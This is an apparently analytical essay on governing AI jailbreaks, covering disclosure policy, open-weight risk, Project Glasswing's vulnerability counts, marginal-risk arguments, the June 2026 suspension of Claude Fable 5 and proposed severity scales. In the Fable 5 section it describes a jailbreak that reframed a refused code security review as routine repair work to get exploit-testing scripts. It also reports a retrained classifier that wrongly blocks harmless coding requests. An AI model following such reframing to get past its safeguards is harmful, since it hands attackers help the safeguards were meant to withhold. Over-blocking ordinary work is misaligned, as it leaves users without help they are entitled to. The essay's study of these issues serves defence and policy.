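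The case for publishing after a fix is stronger, but the reasons differ from those for ordinary software. Software users need to know about a flaw so that they can install the patch. Anthropic follows this practice when it finds flaws in other people's software, aiming to share details within 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for the rest. Users of a hosted model have nothing to install, so publication instead helps other developers with the same weakness and outsiders who want to judge whether the developer's safety case is true. Neither group needs a ready-to-use jailbreak prompt.

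Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposals mostly follow that distinction. They want agreements that keep prompts and harmful answers confidential but let researchers inform governments and other affected developers straight away, and describe their work in general terms after a fix. They also want developers to publish their grading criteria, accept reports all year and share jailbreak data with one another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has already arranged an agreement among its members to share such data.

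In the longer term they propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade each report, notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a limited period of secrecy while the developers work on a fix. They base this on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done the same for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI systems into the centre's existing process, but the tool depends on developers choosing to take part.

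A clearinghouse would have drawbacks. Criminals and foreign intelligence services would want to steal its collection of working jailbreaks, and the slowest developer could hold up publication for everyone. It also couldn't report jailbreaks that nobody had submitted. But the clearinghouse would publish how long each developer takes to fix a reported jailbreak, so outsiders could check a claim such as "we correct dangerous breaks within a month" against a record that the developer didn't write.

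### Models that nobody can patch

None of these responses works on a copy of an open-weight model that someone has already downloaded. The developer can release a corrected version, but an attacker has no reason to switch. A company that hosts the model can add classifiers and close accounts, but anyone can avoid those restrictions by running the model on their own hardware.

Davies's figure that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to break therefore understates the difference between them and hosted models. Even if their safeguards took as long to break, the first break would be permanent. R has no limit, so P would have to last as long as anybody kept a copy of the model.

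For this reason, the safety case by Clymer and colleagues covers only hosted models. The developer of an open-weight model has to use claims that are true on the day of release and don't depend on anything the developer does afterwards. An inability argument can meet that standard if the developer has tested the model after deliberately training it to be dangerous, as OpenAI did with GPT-OSS. The argument still needs a margin for error, because someone may later find a better way to train the same weights.

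A developer can also argue that releasing an open-weight model adds little risk because another model already gives the same dangerous help. This argument holds up longer if the other model is also open-weight, since nobody can withdraw that one either. A hosted rival that gives the help when jailbroken may fix its safeguards next month, and the open-weight model would then be the easier source.

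## What is gained while a safeguard holds

A safeguard can be worth having even if somebody will eventually break it. Game publishers buy copy protection that they expect to be cracked, because a few weeks without a crack cover the period when a game earns much of its money. AI developers can make the same argument only if a few weeks without a jailbreak protect something comparable, and their position differs from a publisher's in several respects.

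### How far the comparison with games holds

Revenue from a PC game largely fades within twelve weeks, but harm from a model doesn't. Someone who wants to break into a hospital's network gains as much from a jailbreak in the model's fortieth week as in its first. If misuse would do the same damage every week, a safeguard that holds for six weeks prevents about 12% of a year's damage and makes the remaining weeks no safer. The next release doesn't give the developer a fresh start either, since a new model usually keeps its predecessor's dangerous abilities and adds to them.

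The damage a jailbreak can do shrinks if somebody works to reduce it. A jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell is useless today only because defenders have dealt with the flaw.

A publisher also pays for protection out of the revenue it protects. If stricter classifiers cost an AI developer $2 million a month in computing and lost customers, and prevented an expected $10 million a month in damage to other people, the developer would be $2 million a month worse off unless courts, regulators or customers made it answer for the damage. A publisher with $10 million of its own revenue at stake would readily pay the $2 million. The public also gets many of the benefits of a release, so this is not an argument for maximum caution. But a developer's willingness to accept a certain time-to-break is poor evidence that everyone else should accept it. A publisher with twenty games can also offset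 losses from a few early cracks with revenue from the others, whereas nineteen uneventful AI releases would not make up for an epidemic enabled by the twentieth.

AI developers can repair a hosted model after a jailbreak, which is one advantage they have over publishers of cracked games. If attackers need 30 days to find each new jailbreak and the developer needs three days to close it, the model is exposed for three days in every 33, or 9% of the time. This figure is only meaningful for slow attacks, and a repair can't take back answers the model has already given. That matters less for code that exploits a software flaw, which loses most of its value once people have installed the fix, than for correct instructions for making a pathogen, which remain accurate.

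Games also have no close substitutes. A pirate who wants *Crimson Desert* won't settle for a different cracked game, so Denuvo can protect one publisher's game even if others are cracked. Someone who wants help with malware doesn't care whose model provides it, so one model's safeguard prevents less harm when another model will help.

On most of these points, delay alone is less valuable for AI than for games. It becomes much more valuable if people use the time to make the misuse less harmful.

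### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, based a strategy on using the time while a safeguard holds. She was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, locking down model weights and building safeguards into models.

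Toner accepts that terrorists might use AI to attack critical infrastructure or make biological weapons, but doubts that anyone can restrict access indefinitely. Training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, but matching last year's best model gets cheaper. A task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. A policy aimed at the most advanced systems can work by monitoring a few huge data centres, but one aimed at a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to hack a power grid, has to cover more and more people as the cost falls.

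Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until the traces in anyone's garden soil were enough. Inspectors would have to become steadily more intrusive and would still achieve less.

Toner therefore proposes treating the gap between the frontier and widely available models as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. The buffer starts when people can clearly foresee the capability, so better forecasting, for example through studies of uplift, lengthens it by making it start earlier. Toner supports modest restrictions because they also lengthen the buffer, by postponing wide availability.

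The underlying idea is slightly older. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argued that controlling which systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. It called for society to reduce the harm a given capability does once people have it.

AISI uses the buffer to explain what safeguards are for. It thinks strong defences on the most capable and widely used systems can delay the point at which malicious uses become cheap and common, giving people time to deploy beneficial applications, strengthen governance and make society more resilient. It doesn't expect safeguards to prevent all misuse, or expect every model that reaches a dangerous level to have good ones.

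Time-to-break can therefore be judged against the model's lead over unprotected models. For a model that the public can use, the buffer ends when attackers can get past its safeguards or when an unprotected model catches up with it, whichever comes first. If the lead is six months, safeguards that last two months leave the other four uncovered, and safeguards that last ten months add little after the sixth. A secret jailbreak ends the buffer only for the people who have it, while a published one may end it for everyone until the developer fixes the vulnerability.

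Toner acknowledges that the strategy may fail. Several threats might arrive at once, or someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. It may also be too hard to overhaul the security of critical infrastructure in the time available.

### Project Glasswing

The best-documented attempt to use such a buffer began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's progress report from May, said the public couldn't use the model yet because no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later, nine weeks after Glasswing began, it released Fable 5 to the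 public. From then on, the defenders' head start depended partly on how well Fable 5's classifiers held.

In the first weeks, the partners reported more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. By October, the count for April to July had reached at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That figure counts discoveries rather than fixes, and attackers can still find a flaw until it is fixed.

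Fixes are easier to track in open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. By late May it had found 23,019 candidate flaws in more than 1,000 projects, and Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 91% were real and 62% were serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75.

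Anthropic gave good reasons for the low number. Its disclosure policy gave maintainers 90 days, and most of that time was still left. Some fixes probably went uncounted because nobody announced them. Many maintainers are also overworked, to the point that some asked Anthropic to slow down.

The 90 days have since passed for those early reports. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the vulnerability researcher Patrick Garrity, counted 37,966 findings and 217 fixes in Anthropic's figures of November 2. In the eight weeks before that, Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Only 7,349 of the findings appeared in its public ledger, and Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives a breakdown of them:

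| Status in the ledger | Findings |
| --- | --- |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |

The 217 shouldn't be compared with the partners' 129,000, because the ledger appears to cover only Anthropic's own scanning of open-source code. The 217 is also probably an undercount. Garrity (2026) pointed out in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that in September, Anthropic claimed 421 patched flaws on its dashboard while the ledger listed 202. But even if the November figure were doubled, maintainers would have fixed only about 1% of the findings.

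Many of the findings may not need fixing. Garrity reports that among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and decided that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, with nine still awaiting a verdict. One project's experience may not be typical, but maintainers have to do this sorting before they can fix anything.

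Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the company had exaggerated the danger. The number is weak evidence either way, because exploitation would be low if the flaws were unimportant or if defenders had reached them first. Schneier had objected earlier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it wouldn't release.

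Human labour limits the benefit here. Poireault reports that by October Anthropic had manually reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had begun sending unverified reports in bulk to maintainers who asked for them. This moves the backlog from Anthropic to the volunteers. Companies that fix their own code patch it much faster. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, using a publicly available model weaker than Mythos Preview. Another month of delay is very useful to an organisation like Mozilla, which has engineers who can use the time. For a project with one overworked volunteer, money or a second maintainer might help more.

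Anthropic has since made early access a standing arrangement. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access to Anthropic's most capable models for vetted security professionals. The versions for everyone else block most cyber work. The Hacker News reports that in a test of 50 cybersecurity tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 blocked all 50 for ordinary users and 46 for users with the basic defensive level. At the next level, meant for people authorized to test systems by attacking them, it blocked none and completed 34, as many as with no safeguards. A jailbreak that gave an ordinary user the same results would remove the advantage that vetting is supposed to create.

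### Biology takes longer

Nobody can patch a human immune system in two weeks, which was the average time maintainers took to fix a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. Toner lists the kind of work that a biological buffer would have to hold, while disclaiming any expertise in the field:

- Companies that make DNA to order would screen what customers buy, and other suppliers would control access to key materials and services.
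- Researchers would develop vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens, and manufacturers would prepare to scale up production quickly.
- Governments would stockpile protective equipment such as masks.
- Health agencies would expand the monitoring that detects outbreaks early.

Most of these measures also help against natural epidemics, so they are useful even if no attack comes. They also take years to put in place. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping them do so.

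There is much less evidence that anyone is using this buffer in biology than in software. Toner proposes the measures without showing that they are under way, and biology has no public record like the one Garrity uses to count Anthropic's fixes. Some American decisions in 2025 worked against such measures. President Trump revoked the executive order whose DNA screening rules Toner cites as a model, though a later order required officials to revise or replace the screening framework. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, a technology valued for how quickly manufacturers can adapt it to a new disease. Those decisions don't show what other countries have done or what has happened since. But a developer that justifies a biological safeguard on the grounds that it gives people time to build defences needs to show that somebody is building them,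 which a general appeal to resilience doesn't do.

### When attackers can switch

A buffer also depends on models that the developer doesn't control. FAR.AI concludes in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that the security of the ecosystem depends greatly on the weakest models that attackers can reach. An attacker who tries several models in turn may give up or attract attention before finding one that breaks, but this is less likely when the weakest model is easier to jailbreak.

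A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose there are 100 would-be attackers and two equally capable models. Model A takes ten hours to break and model B takes two. The number of attackers willing to continue halves with every 20 hours of work. Of the 100 attackers, 90 choose whichever model is easier to break and ten try only A, perhaps because they already have accounts there.

| Hours to break A | Hours to break B | Attackers who get help |
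| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2 | 91 |
| 100 | 2 | 84 |
| 10 | 20 | 71 |
| 100 | 20 | 45 |

If A's developer makes its model ten times harder to break, the number of attackers who get help falls by only 7%, because nearly all of them were using B. If B's developer makes the same improvement instead, the number falls by 22%, and not more, because A is then the easier target. If both improve, it halves. The developer with the worst safeguards can therefore do the most good by improving them, but it may also care least about doing so.

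The result changes if A is the better model and its help makes an attack three times as likely to succeed as B's does. At ten hours, A is worth the extra trouble and all 100 attackers use it. At 100 hours, the ninety who are willing to switch use B instead, and the expected number of successful attacks drops by 60%. These numbers are invented, like those for persistence in the uplift model, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Strong safeguards provide most of their benefit while a model can do something dangerous that its poorly protected rivals can't.

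### How long a lead lasts

The least protected model available often has no effective safeguards. The Chinese company Z.ai publishes the weights of its GLM models. The safety non-profit SaferAI tested one of them, GLM-5.2, on offensive hacking and on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. An attacker with a computer that can run such a model doesn't need a jailbreak.

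Such models trail the frontier by some months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a public proprietary model first reached its score on an index of general ability. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears.

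The lag seems to be longer for cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from October, found a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, using an index from the research group Epoch AI. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

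AISI noticed a similar difference in 2025, when the lag was four months on a set of standard benchmarks and up to eight months on long tasks. It suggested that developers behind the frontier may tune their models more heavily for well-known benchmarks, or that open models may struggle more with long tasks. Either would make the general index a poor guide to dangerous work, which tends to involve long tasks. All these estimates count the lag from the release of a closed model. Its developer may have had the ability for some time before that, and could have started warning defenders then.

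If open-weight models catch up four to seven months after Glasswing's launch on April 7, one with hacking skills similar to Mythos Preview's would appear between early August and early November 2026. This forecast is rough, since a large jump like Mythos Preview may take longer than usual to copy. Open-weight models have already caught up in general ability. Ergo's score matches that of Fable 5, the public version of a Mythos-class model, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed that level by November 4, less than five months after Fable 5's release. Anthropic's ledger listed 217 fixes two days before Kimi's weights came out.

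### The marginal-risk claim

If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, a developer may argue that its release adds no risk and is therefore safe, even if people use the model to do harm.

Developers have built versions of the claim into their safety frameworks. OpenAI said in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar provision, on the grounds that Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small. Meta's 2025 framework went further. It reserved the highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so a model no more dangerous than its rivals wouldn't reach it. Anthropic also appealed to marginal risk in June 2026, when it objected to the US government's order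 to suspend Fable 5.

The claim can be correct as a prediction about one release. In the two-model example, removing A when it takes 100 hours to break would hardly help anyone, and it would take a useful model away from everybody else, including people who use it for defence.

Justifying a release by pointing to other developers' models becomes a problem when every developer does it, because each release then becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose a rule lets developers release any model that raises the existing risk by no more than 10%. If each release adds the full 10%, the risk more than doubles after eight releases and reaches about 4.6 times its original level after sixteen, although every developer followed the rule. No single safety case shows the total increase, because each one measures only the risk added since the previous release.

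OpenAI anticipated part of this problem. Before lowering its requirements, it promised to confirm that the risk landscape had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic promised in the same situation to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government for regulation. These conditions would slow the weakening of safeguards and make it visible. However, they rely on each developer to assess itself, and a promise to stay a little better than the worst competitor sets no minimum level of protection.

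A fixed baseline would limit the total increase. Regulators could compare every new model with what was available on a chosen date, so they would see small increases add up. But a company that joined late might then have to withhold a model that added nothing to what was already available, because other companies had used up the allowance. The baseline would also be out of date after a few years.

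Critics can also dispute whether an equally capable substitute exists, as the claim requires. For cyberattacks, the open-weight substitutes are still months behind. The claim is weakest for a frontier model's newest abilities, which attackers are least likely to have already, and stronger for older or smaller models. A developer making the claim should therefore name the substitute and show test results for both models on the dangerous task, since similar scores on general benchmarks could hide a large gap.

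Alongside its leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which lists attacks that any frontier model should withstand, using only defences that other developers already run in their products. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that every weakness FAR.AI found belongs to a known class of attack with a known defence, and that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. If the weaker developers met the standard, the others would have fewer bad examples to point to. The calculation with two models suggests that bringing the weaker developers up to the standard would also reduce risk more than further work on the strongest safeguards.

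A standard of this kind can't do much about weights that people have already downloaded. Once an open-weight model has a dangerous ability, stronger safeguards on hosted models no longer keep that ability from anyone who can run the open model. The harm it does then depends on how much of the defensive work is finished by that point.

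## Whether one jailbreak should take a model off the market

Whoever learns of a jailbreak has to decide whether the model can stay available while the developer fixes the problem. In June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 was released, the US government decided that the model could not stay available. Anthropic thought the jailbreak was minor, and the government thought it was serious. They also disagreed about how serious a jailbreak has to be to justify taking a model off the market.

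### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested the model that week and got past some of its cybersecurity safeguards. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so the same day, adding that the hacking abilities of every leading model were a concern. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

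On Friday the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Anthropic did neither. Just after 5 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who ordered it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Under US export rules, giving a foreigner access inside the United States also counts as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut everyone off. Willison (2026), a programmer who was sending the model a test message every minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m.

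An export control was a strange way to address a jailbreak. As written, the order let any American keep using the jailbreak but barred foreign engineers at Anthropic from using the model they would have to fix. Its legal basis was also uncertain. An essay in the Harvard Law Review asked whether a company exports anything when someone abroad sends a prompt and gets a reply.

### Where the accounts differ

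Officials have given more than one reason for the order. A Bloomberg report in News Times (2026) says Lutnick's letter gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report on the same letter, says officials feared that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could deploy the models. Both reports can be right if Lutnick named a risk without giving evidence for it.

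In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler said CAISI, another part of the department, does such assessments, and that the order had not needed review by other agencies.

The jailbreak may not have been the only cause. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) adds a report that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials hadn't raised this when they discussed the jailbreak.

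The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get the company to pull the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call in which officials set the deadline but gave no details of the threat. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Anthropic's side doesn't deny keeping the model available, and says it told officials that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same things.

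Anthropic also says the government explicitly approved the release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Two days earlier, a source close to the company had claimed only that the government knew about the planned release and didn't object. An administration official complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. That is true, but Anthropic had said publicly at launch that a jailbreak could happen.

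### What the Amazon report showed

Anthropic gave the report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who helped create the Pentagon's first bug bounty and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Her *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* is the only detailed account by an outside reader. According to Moussouris, the researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Opus open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when the researchers presented the job as ordinary repair work. Through several manual steps, they turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

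Moussouris doesn't consider this a bypass. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and a model that can't help with that is much less useful to them. Anthropic described the output a little differently, saying that Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), people familiar with Amazon's concerns said the company was mainly worried about this kind of code, known as a proof of concept. The descriptions may all be accurate, because a script can test a fix by attacking the software and checking that the attack fails.

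Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models and found that several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

These tests are good evidence that the output gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence that the technique could never give them anything new. Officials cared most about whether the public could use Fable 5 to find flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. The researchers' report couldn't show this because they used known and planted flaws. A request to repair a simple program looks much like a request to repair a web browser, and a classifier can't easily tell in advance how hard the flaws will be to find. Anthropic wrote that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities",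 but it doesn't report trying the technique on code whose flaws only Mythos 5 had found. Anthropic or the government may have run that test privately.

Moussouris told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying for the assessment. But Anthropic chose who would see the report, and Moussouris could judge only that report, not the government evaluation that Kessler later mentioned.

### The repair and the return

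Senior technical staff from Anthropic reached Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. Lutnick made a first concession on June 26, allowing a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned the next day.

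The main technical change was a classifier retrained to target the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards before the controls ended.

Moussouris had predicted that Anthropic couldn't meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic blocked the technique, but it conceded that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

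Somebody who repeats Amazon's experiment may get much the same help despite the fix. When the classifier blocks a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. The fix prevents more if the technique would also have worked on harder code, where Opus 4.8 can't match Fable 5.

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that, according to a letter from Lutnick, Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks in the models, collaborate on future releases and notify the government of malicious activity. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress had asked Lutnick what evidence the department had used, what criteria it would apply in restoring access, and whether it had tested other models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Kessler's testimony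 a month later didn't include a standard that other developers could apply to their own models.

### The case for suspending first

Under a strict standard, a demonstrated bypass of a safeguard the release depended on voids the safety case until the developer repairs it. A severity standard voids the safety case only if the jailbreak gives attackers serious new ability across many tasks.

Sacks argued for the strict standard using Anthropic's own statements. Anthropic had called Mythos-class models too dangerous for the general public, and according to Sacks it had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. Fable 5 was the same model behind safeguards, so the case for releasing it depended on those safeguards. Sacks thought a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon would almost have to be serious. On this view, once someone has found a way past the safeguards, it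 is up to the developer to show that the damage is limited.

The strict standard also protects people while nobody knows how far a jailbreak extends. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites an example from Anthropic's documentation of Fable 5. AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to long tasks in which the model works as an agent. A jailbreak that looks narrow at first may therefore become much broader within days. Anthropic and the government spent about two weeks reviewing the Amazon report. If the report had turned out to be the first sign of a worse jailbreak, keeping the model available during the review would have given attackers two weeks to exploit it.

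A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A pause of a few days would probably have harmed the company less than the suspension did. But by pausing, Anthropic would have accepted that a finding it considered harmless was enough to take a model away from hundreds of millions of people.

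### Would the strict standard halt every release?

Anthropic said that the standard behind the order, applied to everyone, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Whether it would depends on how often people report bypasses and how long repairs take. Suppose that somebody reports a new bypass after every ten days of availability, and that the model is then off the market for 18 days of repairs, the same length of time that the controls on Fable 5 lasted. The model would be available for ten days in every 28, or 36% of the time. If repairs took one day, it would be available 91% of the time.

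The claim therefore depends on how quickly developers can repair a bypass and how often a report counts as one. Negotiation took up much of the 18 days, so a developer with an agreed procedure should be faster. But reports could come far more often than every ten days if trivial ones counted. Consistent enforcement would also have taken other companies' models off the market, such as Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which FAR.AI jailbroke cheaply in July.

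The strict standard can also penalize a developer for being careful. Anthropic said other public models could discover the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report "without requiring a bypass". Fable 5 needed one because Anthropic had tried to block the request. If every bypass leads to a suspension, a developer can lower its risk of suspension by blocking fewer requests.

Regulators could avoid that by counting only bypasses that produce behaviour the safety case says the safeguards must prevent. This would bring the two standards closer together, but they would still differ when it was unclear whether a bypass produced such behaviour. The strict standard would suspend the model until the developer showed that it didn't, while the severity standard would leave the model available until somebody showed that it did.

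Suspending a model can also reduce security, because defenders lose it too. More than 80 security executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. They wrote that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. But an administration official told Axios that no other model met the bar Mythos had set. The official's view implies that defenders lost a tool they couldn't replace, while the signatories' view implies that attackers lost very little.

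The severity standard has its own weakness, which is that somebody has to measure severity quickly and honestly.

### How the severity scale works

Anthropic's draft scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informational, to CJS-4, for critical ones. The levels between them are low, medium and high, and each should be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores:

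- Capability gain is what the jailbreak adds to attackers' existing tools. The top score is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- Breadth measures how many targets, tasks or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization measures how little effort and prompting skill it takes to get from the known technique to a working attack.
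- Discoverability measures how easily an attacker can learn the technique.

Adding the scores makes sense if each point multiplies the danger by some factor, as on a logarithmic scale. A jailbreak with no capability gain doesn't fit such a scale, because it adds no danger however broad or well known the technique is. The draft therefore has a separate rule that stops the scoring at CJS-0.

The computed level is only a floor because some dangers may not show up in the four numbers. Anthropic's examples include a jailbreak that the developer can't block soon and one that becomes worse when combined with another open finding. But the floor doesn't protect against a developer that scores capability gain as zero.

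Anthropic found that other models could do everything in the Amazon report. On that evidence, the jailbreak added no capability and would presumably rate CJS-0, or informational, on Anthropic's scale, yet the government had taken a model off the market over it. The rating depends on which code the testers try, and it might have been high if the same technique had also found flaws that only Mythos 5 can find.

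A jailbreak's rating can also fall from severe to zero without the jailbreak changing, as in Anthropic's Log4Shell example, because other tools now give attackers the same help. The lower rating is useful for deciding whether to suspend a model, since a suspension prevents little harm once attackers can get that help elsewhere. But it is a poor measure of the safeguard, which is still just as broken. If rival models improved, the ratings of all a developer's open jailbreaks could fall towards zero, and the developer could report a better record without having fixed anything.

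When Anthropic announced the scale, it didn't name a level at which it would take a model offline. It promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe class, such as one that attackers were using to devastate power grids or banks.

### Who should assign the rating

Anthropic modelled the scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, warns that a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates will have a credibility problem. It favours an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit that already has a draft scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author discloses being a founding member of that scoring project.

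The newsletter also uses the history of CVSS to argue that a jailbreak's danger depends on its setting. The same technique matters much more against an agent that controls a company's servers than against a customer-service chatbot. US federal agencies long used CVSS scores to decide how quickly to patch software, although the scores don't reflect whether attackers are using a flaw or whether the vulnerable system is exposed. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced that approach with a decision process that accounts for such facts.

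CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA rate jailbreaks, after reproducing each attack and testing it on other developers' models. Its axes overlap with Anthropic's:

| What the reviewer asks | Anthropic's axis | CNAS's axis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How much harm does the output add? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many requests or tasks does the technique cover? | Breadth | Universality |
| How easily can other people get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
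| How much work does an attack still take? | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
| Does it work in long conversations and agent tasks? | No separate axis | Depth |

Under the CNAS proposal, the government would match its response to the rating. It could ask for a patch, require broader corrections, limit access to users with verified identities, or cut off public access. It could also help likely victims strengthen their systems. In June, the choices quickly narrowed to a fix within 90 minutes or a shutdown.

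A government reviewer could have settled the main factual dispute by running the technique on difficult code. But government agencies have interests as well. If the Washington Post's report is right, the NSA wanted controls on Anthropic's models before anyone had jailbroken Fable 5. Publishing the reasons for each rating would help outsiders spot bias from either side, provided the details didn't help attackers.

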